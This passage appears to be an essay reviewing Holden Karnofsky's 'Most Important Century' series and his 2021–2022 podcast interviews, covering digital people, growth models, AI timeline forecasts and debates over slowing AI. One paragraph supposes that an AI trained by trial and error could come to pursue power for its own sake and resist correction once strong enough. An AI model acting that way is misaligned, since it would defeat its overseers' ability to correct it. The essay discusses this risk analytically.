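# Holden Karnofsky's interviews on the "Most Important Century", 2021 to 2022

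## The argument Karnofsky wanted to publicise

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator that looks for well-evidenced ways to help people in poor countries, and then Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that takes more risks with its money. In the summer of 2021, while he was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, he started a blog called Cold Takes, where he published the "Most Important Century" series. In it he argued that AI developed in the 21st century could determine humanity's long-run future. He made the same argument on podcasts through 2021 and 2022, including The New York Times's The Ezra Klein Show.

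Karnofsky chose the blog's name as a joke about its pace, since he wrote most posts at least a month before publishing them (*First Post*, 2021). The series itself came out faster. He posted a plan, the *"Most important century" series* roadmap (2021), on 30 June. He published the first full argument, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* (2021), on 13 July and the last post, *Call to vigilance* (2021), on 14 September. Ten days later he added a summary page, *The "most important century" blog post series* (2021).

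Karnofsky wrote the series partly because he was uncomfortable that Open Philanthropy's longtermist team, which makes grants for the sake of people far in the future, was committing large amounts of money and talent based on a belief that few outsiders had examined. In August 2021 he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a long-form podcast, that the reasoning was scattered across conversations, whiteboards and Google Docs, where sceptics could not examine it. He and some colleagues had tried the case out on AI researchers and economists but, he recalled in *AI Timelines*, could not state it precisely enough for anyone to refute it. So Open Philanthropy's staff wrote long technical reports on the main steps and commissioned outside reviews of most of them. The reports were dense and no single document connected them, which Karnofsky meant the series to do.

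Karnofsky said he wanted either more attention for the idea or better criticism of it. He argued that attention would lead to better criticism, because a better-known hypothesis attracts more people able to refute it. This view is slightly convenient, since it treats promoting a claim as a way of testing it. Still, Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the reports, and some reviewers disagreed with the reports on significant points.

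He claimed little originality. In the acknowledgements on the Cold Takes summary page, he credited much of his thinking to Carl Shulman, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and thanked his wife, Daniela Amodei, for reading the roughest drafts. The Amodeis are siblings who co-founded the AI company Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky later went to work there and described the job in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

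In the roadmap, Karnofsky claimed there was "a good chance" that two things would happen. First, people would develop technologies this century that end the period when humans of the present kind do most to shape world events. Second, whatever took over that role would then build very stable civilisations that fill the galaxy for billions of years. The successor might be "digital people" or misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues its own objectives, which are incompatible with what humans want. He thought it very unclear whether all this would be good.

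### Digital people

His first claim is that the long-run future will be radically unfamiliar, and his example is digital people. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* he asks the reader to imagine a computer simulation of a particular person that reacts to simulated hunger, weather or emails just as the original would. He assumes, without defending it at length, that such a person would be conscious and should have human rights. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody knows what consciousness is, but that he saw no great reason why it should need neurons rather than microchips.

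Karnofsky thought the ability to copy digital people mattered more than their escape from death, which he considered minor, though fiction about uploaded minds tends to focus on it. Anyone can copy software, so a digital person could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different approach to a problem, and keep the one that got furthest. She could also run much faster than a biological human, perhaps thousands or millions of times faster.

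A digital person would live in a programmed environment, which could free her from disease and violence or give the server's owner almost unlimited power over her. A ruler could even program the software to restore the whole society to an earlier state whenever someone was about to replace him. Karnofsky called this kind of permanence lock-in and found it disturbing, though he noted that the same method could permanently protect human rights. Digital people could live anywhere that computers run, so they could also settle other star systems much more easily than we could. He concluded that such a world could be very good or very bad, and that its early years might irreversibly determine which.

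### The growth loop

A reader can accept all of that and still think it is 100,000 years away. Karnofsky's second claim is that it could come much sooner, which he based on an argument from the economics of growth.

He set out the argument in *The Duplicator*, a post named after a machine in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes instant copies of people. In standard models, an economy's output depends on its labour, its capital (machines, energy and so on) and its productivity. People supply labour, and they also have ideas, which raise productivity. If the extra output then lets people raise more children, the larger population has more ideas, which raise output again.

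Karnofsky illustrated the argument with corn. Two people live on two units of food. Each has an idea that doubles the harvest, so the two units become eight. Eight units can feed eight people, who have eight ideas. The easy ideas are now gone, so each new one raises the harvest by only half. Together, the eight ideas still multiply the harvest by about 26, to 205 units, and soon there are 205 people having ideas. The growth rate of an economy like this keeps rising. Karnofsky noted in a footnote that this acceleration requires the number of people to grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas.

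He thought the world economy had behaved roughly this way for most of its history. His evidence was a curve that David Roodman of Open Philanthropy had fitted to several thousand years of output, though he acknowledged an open debate over whether Roodman had chosen the right shape of curve. The demographic transition began a couple of hundred years ago. As people grew richer, they began to have fewer children, so more output made people richer instead of increasing the population. People kept producing new ideas, but their number no longer rose with output, and growth settled at a few per cent a year.

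Anything that could turn resources into more minds would restore the feedback loop. The Duplicator and digital people would both do this, but the candidate Karnofsky took most seriously was an AI he named PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines PASTA as one or more AI systems that can together do essentially all the human work that speeds up science and technology. With PASTA, a richer economy could buy more computers, run more AI researchers on them and get more ideas, including ideas for making AI researchers cheaper. The economy might then double every year or every month. This could happen even if PASTA were no cleverer than people and not good at everything they do.

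The argument depends heavily on AI doing all the steps of research. Computers already helped with research in 2021, but no explosion followed because, by Karnofsky's account, humans still had to do some of the steps and the number of humans was limited. An AI that did nine-tenths of the work might leave the same bottleneck in place.

Karnofsky also saw PASTA as a source of danger. He expected developers to build it by machine learning, in which a system adjusts itself through huge amounts of trial and error until it gets good results. The developers would know that it worked but not what it was aiming at. A system that found during training that it scored well whenever it gained control of more electric power might come to pursue electric power for its own sake, and people might not notice until it was strong enough to resist correction. He compared this to evolution, which shaped humans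 to pass on their genes, although many people care more about status or pleasure.

### The forecasts of 2021

The third claim is the reason the title refers to this century. Karnofsky's forecasts were for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. PASTA would qualify. In *AI Timelines* he put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He published these forecasts alongside the estimates he had drawn on.

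| Estimate, as Karnofsky gave it in 2021 | By 2036 | Mid-century | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's own | more than 10% | about 50% by 2060 | about two-thirds |
| Comparison with the brain's computation | more than 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% by 2060 | about 70% |
| Years, researchers and computation spent on AI so far, and nothing else | 8% | 13% by 2060 | 20% |

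Karnofsky relied most on the comparison with the brain in a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra, which he summarised in *Forecasting transformative AI*. Cotra asked what it would cost to train a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when somebody could afford it. The estimate for 2021 was around a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth, but she projected that computing would get cheaper and that AI budgets would reach a trillion dollars or more. He conceded that the method was complex, rested on several very uncertain guesses, and treated computing power as the main obstacle.

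The survey was weaker support than it appears. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers for a 2017 paper. The median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than humans was about 2061. When the team asked a random subset about the automation of all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same event, the median was about 2138. In *Are we "trending toward" transformative AI?*, Karnofsky took the gap as a sign that the researchers had not thought very hard about the question.

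Karnofsky also acknowledged that no expert consensus supported his argument. No field of AI forecasting existed, he wrote, and many of the reports he cited came from the organisation he helped to run. The 10% figure for 2036 still sounded daring to many people in 2021, but it no longer does. In her first Substack post, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to justify the figure.

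### "Wild" on any view

Karnofsky expected readers to find the thesis too wild to believe, a reaction that had kept him sceptical for years. His fourth claim is a reply to it. In *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild* he considers someone who thinks that humanity will spread through the galaxy, but only in 100,000 years. On a chart of the galaxy's history, that date is less than a pixel from his own, so this person must also believe that we live at an extraordinary moment. Someone who thinks humanity will never spread through the galaxy must be confident about the limits of technology, or about human extinction, at a time when people have only just built their first computers and spacecraft. Karnofsky himself gave the various ways it might never happen a combined probability of more than 50%, but he disagreed with people who thought them overwhelmingly likely.

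He made the same point about economic growth in *This Can't Go On*, using a calculation he adapted from the blog Overcoming Bias. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year, about the rate in rich countries, and so doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size (1.02⁸²⁰⁰). Nobody could get beyond the galaxy in that time, even at the speed of light. Dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom gives about 5 × 10⁶⁹ atoms, which Karnofsky rounded up to 10⁷⁰. Every atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. He often rounded the period to 10,000 years, over which 2% growth multiplies the economy by about 10⁸⁶, or ten thousand trillion of today's world economies for each atom.

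So growth at this rate has to end. It may fade into stagnation, a catastrophe may stop it, or it may first speed up and reach the limits early. An economy could double every year for at most about 250 years. Karnofsky reckoned that even if growth only slows, this century is probably one of the 80 or so fastest-growing there will ever be.

Some readers asked Karnofsky why quality of life could not keep rising without more and more material, and he answered them in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. They had a point, because economic output measures what people value, not how much material they use. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that there is some limit to the value people can get out of an atom. That seems safe to assume at these magnitudes. In *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky imagined other readers telling him to call back in a few thousand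 years, and their objection is harder to answer. He replied that he tries to think like an observer billions of years old, to whom present growth has only just begun. That is a fair way to look at history, but a ceiling 8,200 years away is little evidence of what will happen by 2100, so he needed the AI forecasts to make his case about this century.

### The "Call to Vigilance"

The last claim is that we, Karnofsky included, are not ready. In *How to make the best of the most important century?* he describes two ways of thinking about what to do. People who favour "caution" fear above all that someone will build PASTA in a rush, so they want to slow AI development down and get the great powers to cooperate. People who favour "competition" care most about who builds it first, and many of them want to speed up the countries or companies they trust. The same step can look vital to one group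 and harmful to the other. Karnofsky gives weight to both views but worries that competition will win by default, because beating the bad guys is more exciting than avoiding an accident.

Which group is right depends partly on how hard it is to keep AI from becoming misaligned, and specialists disagreed widely about that. In an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, some respondents put the chance that misalignment would drastically spoil the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Karnofsky identified a few things that seemed worth doing whichever group was right, such as technical research on alignment and work on the open strategic questions. People could already donate to useful work, he wrote, but even a trillion dollars sent to the right place would not let anyone stop worrying about alignment.

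Karnofsky ended the series with *Call to Vigilance*, in which he asked convinced readers not to rush to "do something" and then move on. He wrote that the thought of a billion-dollar company makes people want to go for it, while the thought of the most important century made him "somewhat want to vomit" and sit down to think. He wanted readers to take whatever actions were already clearly good and otherwise put themselves in a position to be useful later, for example by learning about AI or national security or by moving their careers closer to either. He also suggested meeting other people with the same concerns. He thought the best place to do so was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Readers who wanted to do something that day could fill in a form with their skills and interests so that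 Karnofsky would know where to find them.

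## The Ezra Klein Show, October 2021

Three weeks after the last post in the series, Karnofsky was the guest on "How to Do the Most Good", a 90-minute episode of The New York Times' *The Ezra Klein Show*. Klein, a columnist, had followed effective altruism for five or six years and had given a lot of his own money through GiveWell. The episode's title mentioned neither AI nor the century. Open Philanthropy's *In the News* page lists it as "Warning: This Episode Gets Really Weird About How Much Good You Can Do", which describes the second half better.

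In his introduction, which opens the newspaper's *Transcript: Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* (2021), Klein warned that the conversation would go to "very strange places" and was not the show's normal fare. He admitted to "a lot of trouble believing" Karnofsky's wilder predictions but thought that entertaining them could help people see the present more clearly. He called this worldview diversification, a term he borrowed from Open Philanthropy. He used it to mean keeping several pictures of the world in mind, some of them outlandish, and putting off choosing between them for as long as possible. He described each episode of his show as a small exercise in it.

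### Bed nets first

The argument about AI starts about halfway through the interview. Klein first asked about GiveWell, which Karnofsky had started because he wanted a product-review site for charities and could not find one. In 2006 and 2007, charity evaluators mostly looked at how much a charity spent on overheads, which told him little about how many people a donation would help. GiveWell looked for programmes that had strong evidence and low costs and could use more money. His example was the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out insecticide-treated bed nets, costing about $5 each, and checks that they arrive. GiveWell estimated that saving a life this way cost $3,000 to $5,000.

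Klein objected that this was like looking for your keys only under the lamppost, since nobody can run a randomised trial on averting a war. Karnofsky replied that the lit area is a sensible place to start, and that Open Philanthropy had since gone beyond it. It practises what he called hits-based giving, in which one enormous success can make up for many grants that achieve little. He had studied the history of philanthropy and found such successes, including the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research in Mexico and Katharine McCormick's funding of the contraceptive pill.

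The conversation then turned to hens, and to what Open Philanthropy itself meant by worldview diversification. Karnofsky estimated that campaigns against cages free several hens for life per dollar. At three hens per dollar, the $4,000 that might save one person from malaria would free 12,000 hens. If a hen matters 1% as much as a person, those hens count for as much as 120 people, and a donor who wants to do the most good should give everything to the hens. If a hen matters a millionth as much, they count for about a hundredth of a person, and the donor should give them nothing. Karnofsky noted that freeing a hen and saving a life are not strictly comparable. Nobody knows the right number, and he did not want to run an organisation that bets everything on a guess. So Open Philanthropy splits its money into buckets and spends each one as though a different ethical outlook were correct.

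Klein, who is vegan, said he still recoiled at comparing chickens with people. He also worried that effective altruists had come to admire hard-heartedness. He described a thought experiment about a burning building with a family in one room and valuable art in another, and suspected that many effective altruists would now save the art, sell it and buy bed nets. Karnofsky said he would not, and that people can learn from a rigorous argument and still decline to follow it all the way.

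Klein and Karnofsky discussed longtermism last. Klein called it "mathematical moral blackmail", because a future with trillions of people can outweigh anything we might do for people alive today. Karnofsky answered that Open Philanthropy would never be exclusively longtermist, and gave climate change as his main example of something that might still matter in a billion years. Klein then quoted a 2018 plan in which Open Philanthropy expected to give longtermist causes at least half of its money, and asked what had persuaded him. Karnofsky brought up AI only at that point.

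This order had a clear advantage for a general audience, because listeners had already heard Karnofsky talk for some 45 minutes about work such as checking whether bed nets arrive. That gave them reason to hear him out when he began to talk about the galaxy. But the order also made the AI thesis look like one more unusual cause, alongside cage-free eggs and housing reform, and it left less than half the episode for the thesis and Klein's objections to it.

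Klein's use of worldview diversification also had a drawback. Open Philanthropy devised the practice largely for disagreements about values, such as how much a hen matters, which evidence may never settle. The claim that AI will transform the world this century is mainly a forecast, so people can give it a probability, look at the evidence and find out later whether they were right. Karnofsky had explained to Klein how to put a number on uncertainty and check it afterwards, but neither tried this on the AI thesis.

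### Three points and a bonus

Klein said that 2021 was still a lot like 1900, with many of the same religions and the same two American parties, and asked why 2300 should be unrecognisable. Karnofsky first answered an objection Klein had not yet raised, that the idea is too wild to be true. He said that the universe is more than ten billion years old, but toolmaking species have existed for only a few million years, and much of what they have achieved came in the last few centuries. He also cited his calculation that growth of 2% a year would eventually be more than the galaxy's atoms could support. Klein interrupted to say that 2% does not sound like much, and Karnofsky replied only that exponential growth is unintuitive.

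When Klein asked why this century should be the most important, Karnofsky reduced the series to three points: the long-run future could be radically unfamiliar, the right kind of AI could bring it about soon by speeding up science and technology, and that kind of AI "looks more likely than not this century". As a "bonus point four", he repeated his opening point that we already live in a strange time for reasons unrelated to AI.

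It is a good, cautious summary. Karnofsky said that he did not know any of this would happen and called it a serious possibility that deserved more attention. The episode did not mention the name PASTA, the comparison with the brain, the survey of AI researchers, or the odds for 2036, 2060 and 2100 that Karnofsky had repeated in a footnote to the last post of the series.

Klein questioned whether AI of this kind would set off explosive growth, and whether anyone should want it to. Nobody on the programme questioned the date by which Karnofsky expected it to arrive, although the idea of a most important century depends on that date. It was probably the hardest part to believe in 2021, since Karnofsky's own examples of what AI could do were beating people at chess and transcribing audio.

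### Would growth take off?

Klein first objected that growth is not accelerating. The world economy had grown by about 2% a year for some time, and many countries were stuck at middle incomes. Karnofsky agreed and said that growth might never accelerate again. He said the demographic transition had broken the growth loop and AI might restore it. This answers Klein, because the forecast always depended on AI. But a few minutes earlier Karnofsky had presented a coming explosion in growth as the continuation of a long trend. If that trend stopped two centuries ago and stagnation is now the default, history supports the forecast much less.

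Klein later asked what would happen if such AI proved impossible. Karnofsky said the future would look "a lot more normal" and that he would expect living standards to stagnate eventually. He cited a paper by the economist Chad Jones, who found that growth over the past century owed a lot to rising education and better use of resources. Neither can continue forever, so long-run growth depends on more minds coming up with ideas.

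Klein next asked what resources faster growth would use, since growth had already damaged the climate and driven species to extinction. Karnofsky first clarified that he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. He then argued that AIs need much less than people do: computers, metal, electricity and cooling, all available in space. That is a reasonable answer about AIs, but Klein was asking about people, who need wood for their houses and someone to build their cars. Karnofsky replied that if nobody could turn the AIs' wealth into better human lives, that would be "really bad news" but still hugely important. He was right that his thesis would still hold, but it would be much less attractive, and Klein's question remained unanswered.

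Klein's best objection was that even if better analysis produces more ideas for medicines, researchers still have to test them on people, and the trials are slow. He did not see how AI would help with that. Karnofsky suggested that a very large number of AI minds, with good enough simulations, could come up with many candidate drugs at once. The trials might then take a few years, but he thought the eventual gains in health could be almost unlimited. He also expected cheap, clean energy from better solar panels.

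This is only a partial answer. A few years' delay hardly matters over a century, but each step of research may have to wait for the results of the one before. If every step takes years, a million extra minds will spend much of their time waiting. Karnofsky came close to conceding the point on 28 October, in *Weak point in "most important century": full automation*. After hearing readers' feedback, he judged this the weakest part of the series. AI might automate 99% of research, but progress could still be held up by the remaining 1%, such as running experiments or getting approval from regulators. He admitted that he had not shown how to avoid this bottleneck.

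His defence in that post was better than the one he gave Klein. He argued that AI could change the world radically without speeding up medicine or most of the economy. It might be enough for AI to automate the development of computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes, because each of these helps produce more of the others. None of them needs a clinical trial, although somebody still has to build and test the machines. Jones himself now expects bottlenecks to restrain growth, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026).

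### "Should we maybe just not?"

Klein's other objections assumed that the technology would work. One came from the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, whom he had interviewed in March 2021 (Locus, *Blinks*, 2021). By Klein's account, Chiang thought that people would be able to make an AI suffer long before they could make one that killed everybody. In an excerpt from that interview on the blog New Savanna (2021), Klein suggested that if happy machines cost almost nothing to copy, we might have a duty to create billions of them. Chiang answered that making machines suffer would be much easier than giving them fulfilling lives.

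When Klein brought this up, Karnofsky talked about other dangers. He most feared misaligned AI, but he also feared a race won by the most eager and least careful developers. He hoped instead for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls the long reflection, a period in which civilisation takes its time and makes moral progress before it does anything irreversible. That might protect digital minds too, but Karnofsky did not say how anyone would bring it about. Later Klein said that, given how we treat animals, digital beings might not fare well at all. Karnofsky said only "Agree," which was consistent with his calling factory farming inexcusable in the first half of the programme.

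After hearing how many ways things could go wrong, Klein asked, "So should we maybe just not?" He wondered whether people should not try to build this kind of AI, or not push so hard for some other technologies, or even for growth.

Karnofsky said that if it were up to him, the world would move slowly and deliberately, and many people would seriously reflect on whether this was a good idea before anyone did something dramatic and irreversible. But he said, "I think this is coming." He saw very strong economic incentives and did not think it viable for the whole world to leave AI alone. He also expected great benefits from AI, as from technology in general, and concluded that people should treat it as coming and work out how to respond.

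He was probably right that the whole world would not stop developing AI, but it might still slow down, and he had written about ways to do that only three weeks before. On Cold Takes he had suggested discouraging governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and encouraging AI labs to think harder before they published or scaled up their work. He had also proposed an AI version of the Pugwash conferences, which try to reduce the risk of war between countries. He thought such steps could allow more time for safety research and for building trust. None of this came up on the show, so listeners heard about a worldwide halt and about accepting that AI was coming, but little about the options in between.

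Klein pressed the point by describing the outlook of the novelist Richard Powers, with whom he had spoken the week before, according to Ezra's Bookshelf's *This Conversation With Richard Powers Is a Gift* (2021). Powers wants humanity to live in a closer relationship with nature without giving up technology. In Klein's version of this view, the world could run on solar power within a few decades and is already rich enough for everyone to have plenty. He asked why we should take an enormous gamble on settling the stars when we could "chill a little bit", share more and protect the climate.

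Karnofsky repeated that this did not seem to be an option. He then gave two reasons for wanting growth anyway. Many people still do not get enough to eat, and he did not expect that to change without more growth. He also feared that in an economy that never grew, one person could gain only if another lost. These are serious arguments against ending growth now, but they are weak arguments for an AI explosion, because someone could want poor countries to grow at ordinary rates for another fifty years without wanting AI to double the world economy every year.

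Klein replied that the world could already feed those people but chose not to. He said it was also failing to vaccinate poorer countries against COVID-19. He thought vaccinating them would take a couple of billion dollars and a good global mobilisation. He saw no reason to expect the same short-sighted societies to do better when change was much faster and some of those who needed compassion were digital.

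Karnofsky answered that humanity had not solved its problems but had made a lot of progress on them over the last few hundred years. He had been looking into this, and on the day the episode came out he published the first of several Cold Takes posts on whether life has got better. But this history fits Klein's worry quite well. If societies need generations to correct their mistakes, they will struggle when mistakes come faster and some are permanent. Karnofsky then said he was not sure what Klein was asking. Klein replied more bluntly that if things might go badly, and such rapid change may be more than people can manage decently, perhaps we should be stopping those who are trying to bring it about.

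At this point Karnofsky agreed that Klein might be right, but he did not want to take on the job of stopping people from building technologies that address real problems. This was partly because it would be strange to do so based on a grand vision of the long-run future, which he did not think he had. He also doubted that it would work. Open Philanthropy chooses causes that are important, neglected and tractable, and he did not think it could make much progress on this one.

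This is the least convincing part of the interview. Open Philanthropy had pursued other causes despite low odds of success, and Karnofsky had spent part of the first half explaining why a funder should sometimes take long shots. If misaligned AI was his greatest fear, even a small chance of slowing the race deserved more than a few sentences. He gave a better reason a moment later, after Klein had moved on to advice, when he said that most attempts to improve the most important century could turn out really good or really bad, depending on which considerations matter most. Slowing AI down is a good example, since it might give safety researchers more time or might let less careful developers take the lead. If he had said this in answer to Klein's question, listeners would have understood that he was unsure whether slowing down was wise as well as whether it was possible.

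Klein's views changed within two years. In March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, he recorded a solo episode, *My View on A.I.* (2023), about his new belief that AI might soon change faster than was safe for society. Later that year he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours how he would slow it down, with an approach unlike anything suggested in the 2021 conversation. He thought politicians would lose if they simply called for a pause, but could win by making companies meet a standard before releasing a product. For instance, if Congress required companies to explain how their systems reach their answers, development would slow because nobody yet knew how to do that.

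### Advice for listeners

Near the end, Klein asked what someone who took all this seriously should do. Karnofsky said he wished he had a better answer. He repeated the series' comparison with a billion-dollar company but omitted its remark about wanting to vomit.

He did think two things were likely to help whatever happened, namely research on AI alignment and finding and supporting more people who take the situation seriously and think about what is best for humanity rather than for themselves. For further suggestions, he mentioned the blog, where he had also recommended work towards governments with better values.

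Karnofsky gave ordinary listeners little to act on. Few people can do alignment research, and he did not say how to become one of the thoughtful people or where to find them. An hour earlier, he had told the same audience what a bed net costs and roughly how many dollars it takes to save a life. The lack of advice was at least consistent with the series, in which he also told readers not to rush into action.

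Klein ended with his usual request for three book recommendations. Karnofsky chose David Roodman's *Due Diligence*, about whether small loans help the poor, and Robert Kelly's *The Lifeways of Hunter-Gatherers*, though he admitted skipping large parts of it. His third choice was Ord's *The Precipice*, about the dangers that could permanently cut off humanity's future. He added two forthcoming books: *What We Owe the Future*, by the philosopher Will MacAskill, and an untitled one by his wife, Daniela Amodei, on how technology has advanced gender equality. Neither man mentioned that she had co-founded an AI company that year, though 80,000 Hours disclosed her position there in its introduction to a 2023 interview with Karnofsky.

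## Other podcasts and the series' wider reach

On 19 August 2021, almost seven weeks before Klein's episode, 80,000 Hours released an interview of more than two hours with Karnofsky about the series, which he was still finishing. The host was Rob Wiblin, the organisation's head of research.

80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism, and Wiblin was open about his sympathies. He told listeners that longtermism had as strong a claim to common sense as any rival view. He had read the posts in advance, and one of his colleagues had helped illustrate *The Duplicator*. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy was one of his organisation's biggest funders. But because he already liked the thesis, he could skip the basics. Klein mostly asked whether anyone should want the future Karnofsky described, while Wiblin asked how Karnofsky had come to believe in it and what would show that he was wrong.

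### What Wiblin asked

Within about a month of leaving his hedge fund job in 2007, Karnofsky had met people who worried about AI. For years he found their ideas interesting but would not spend money on them, partly because AI experts seemed unconcerned. He eventually decided that most of those experts had not considered the question. He also said that building AI is a different skill from forecasting it, just as an engineer working on clean energy is not necessarily the person to ask about climate projections. Open Philanthropy became willing to fund the work in about 2015 or 2016, but he decided to work on it full time only in the year before the interview.

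Karnofsky had also needed a different kind of argument. Effective altruists had usually told him that the future could hold so many people that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs everything else. He called this argument "track two" at Open Philanthropy and was never comfortable betting on it. "Track one" starts from evidence that something enormous may well happen soon, so it does not depend on astronomical numbers of future people. Track one would have been a better reply to Klein's complaint about "mathematical moral blackmail" than the one Karnofsky gave. The valuation he considered conservative was still rather high, since he supposed that preventing an AI catastrophe might be worth 100 times as much as saving everyone alive today.

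Wiblin, unlike Klein, raised the problem that it is suspicious to find oneself at the most important moment in history. One explanation is that we are in a simulation that a later civilisation is running of its own origins. Karnofsky thought this quite possible. He had even found it hard to take the thesis seriously while its supporters talked happily about settling the galaxy but dismissed simulations as crazy. He and his colleagues looked into the idea and concluded that it changes some of the numbers but has little effect on what anyone should do.

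He also cleared up a common misunderstanding about growth. His forecast depended on growth speeding up again. If the economy keeps growing at 2% a year, he told 80,000 Hours, nothing very strange will happen by 2100. He guessed that it would be four times its present size, and Wiblin worked out seven. Seven is right for a full century, but the 79 years from 2021 to 2100 give about 4.8 (1.02⁷⁹), so Karnofsky's guess was closer.

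When Wiblin asked how the thesis could fail, Karnofsky gave several possibilities. The brain might do far more computation than Open Philanthropy had estimated, chips might stop improving, or society might regulate AI out of existence. AI might also automate science when few transformative discoveries were left to make. He gave examples of evidence that would change his mind. One was a task that honeybees do easily and the largest AI models cannot come close to doing, which would suggest that the comparison with brains was missing something big. Another was a careful study showing that computing would get cheaper for only ten more years. He admitted that the projections he relied on were a simple extrapolation and badly needed improvement. Still, he found it hard to accept any estimate that put the chance of a "super important century" below about 10%.

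Wiblin asked why some of Karnofsky's colleagues knew all these arguments but worked on other things. Karnofsky said there was a "pretty good case" against devoting your life to the thesis, because its "so what" was "under-baked". He funded alignment research and was glad it existed, but he could not say it was making anyone noticeably safer. He could say only that his favourite projects might help. He thought it completely reasonable to work on something else and come back in ten years, when people might know what was needed.

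Karnofsky did mention one policy to 80,000 Hours that would have suited Klein's programme. He said that perhaps nobody should be allowed to build a really huge AI model, or that building one should at least carry a stigma, until the builders could explain why it would not lead somewhere terrible and how they would govern it. He said the idea needed a lot more work. It resembles the standard Klein came to favour in 2023, and it would have been a more useful answer to "So should we maybe just not?" than saying that AI was coming anyway.

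### Wild with Sarah Wilson

Sarah Wilson, an Australian writer, released an interview with Karnofsky, about 52 minutes long, on 22 November 2022. She had already interviewed the philosophers Peter Singer and Will MacAskill about effective altruism and longtermism, and Elise Bohan about misaligned AI. In her notes to *HOLDEN KARNOFSKY* (2022), she presented him as the next stage of a "fascinating-slash-frightening journey" through "potential existential end times".

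Wilson wrote that Karnofsky brought together the debates about AI, effective altruism, longtermism and "anti-growth". He was an odd guest for the anti-growth debate, since he had defended growth on Klein's show. She also made him sound surer than he was. She wrote in her summary that the century "is make-or-break" and that global leaders back his call, but Karnofsky had stressed that no expert consensus supported it. She called him a "Harvard researcher", which looks like a mistake. He had studied at Harvard as an undergraduate, but in 2022 he was running Open Philanthropy.

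Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX had filed for bankruptcy eleven days before the episode. Bankman-Fried had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors. *HOLDEN KARNOFSKY* lists the "now disgraced" Bankman-Fried, Bill Gates and Sam Harris among the people who use GiveWell. Listeners who first heard of Karnofsky through Wilson learned about effective altruism and its scandal at the same time.

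### The Lunar Society

In *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Dwarkesh Patel tested individual steps of the argument harder than Klein or Wiblin had. He released the almost two-hour interview on 3 January 2023 on his podcast The Lunar Society, now the Dwarkesh Podcast. They had probably recorded it before FTX collapsed, because Karnofsky mentions Bankman-Fried as a billionaire who wants to do as much good as possible, without mentioning a scandal.

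Patel could not see how the history of economic growth helped predict when somebody would invent transformative AI. Karnofsky said its only use was to answer people who find the thesis too crazy to consider. If this is one of the 80 or so most significant centuries by growth, its starting chance of being the most important is slightly more than 1%. To raise that to 20%, the evidence about AI has to be about 20 times as likely if the thesis is true as if it is false. For a century picked at random from a million, the evidence would have to be about 250,000 times as likely. This is a reasonable answer to incredulity, but it assumes that the most important century is one of the fastest-growing. Karnofsky also agreed that by growth alone this century looks less special than the last one or two.

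Patel then asked what would happen if growth fell to 0.5% a year. He thought growth at that rate might last 25,000 years, long enough to reach another galaxy. Karnofsky doubted the figures but had none of his own. The arithmetic in *This Can't Go On* implies that after about 32,000 years at that rate, every atom in the galaxy would have to support an economy the size of today's world economy. A hundred more galaxies like ours would allow only about 900 more years of growth. Karnofsky's main reply was that a few centuries of 2% growth would still stand out in such a history.

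### Can anyone predict this?

In 2014 Karnofsky had said he could see how to do good in Africa but not in the far future. Patel read this back to him and asked what had changed. Karnofsky said that more than half the answer was the boring fact that he had kept thinking about it. Most of the rest was the progress of deep learning, which uses large, fairly simple systems that learn from huge amounts of computation. He was struck by Minerva, a language model that got difficult maths problems right about half the time with little special training.

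Patel asked whether anyone at the start of the Industrial Revolution could have made it go better. Karnofsky suggested the Enlightenment philosophers, whose ideas about rights and free speech spread with Britain's influence. Patel replied that they had not foreseen industrialization, and that someone who had might have done harm, like Karl Marx. Karnofsky accepted that John Locke had probably done his work because he thought it worth doing at any time. If so, Locke helped without a forecast. His example supports Karnofsky's advice to do things that are good in any case, but it does little to show that predicting the next revolution helps.

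Patel was also suspicious of Cotra's comparison with the brain. He said that an eight-step calculation might be missing a ninth step, and that Isaac Asimov could perhaps have guessed just as well. Borrowing a challenge from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects misaligned AI to wipe out humanity, he asked whether anyone had ever used such a comparison to predict when AI would gain a new ability. Karnofsky thought the answer might be yes. He recalled that the roboticist Hans Moravec had predicted human-level AI for around 2020, which would look remarkably good if such AI arrived by 2030. He also pointed out that deep learning had started to work well when AI systems were roughly the size of insect or small animal brains. His main objection was that few people had ever tried to make such predictions. The method therefore had no record of failure but little record of success, and Karnofsky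 said only that it looked "fine so far".

### Bottlenecks and robots

Karnofsky still regarded bottlenecks as the best criticism of the thesis. He repeated to Patel the defence he had published after the Klein interview, that automating a few fields, such as energy and AI itself, might be enough. Patel objected that these fields might be the hardest to automate because humanity had only recently made progress in them.

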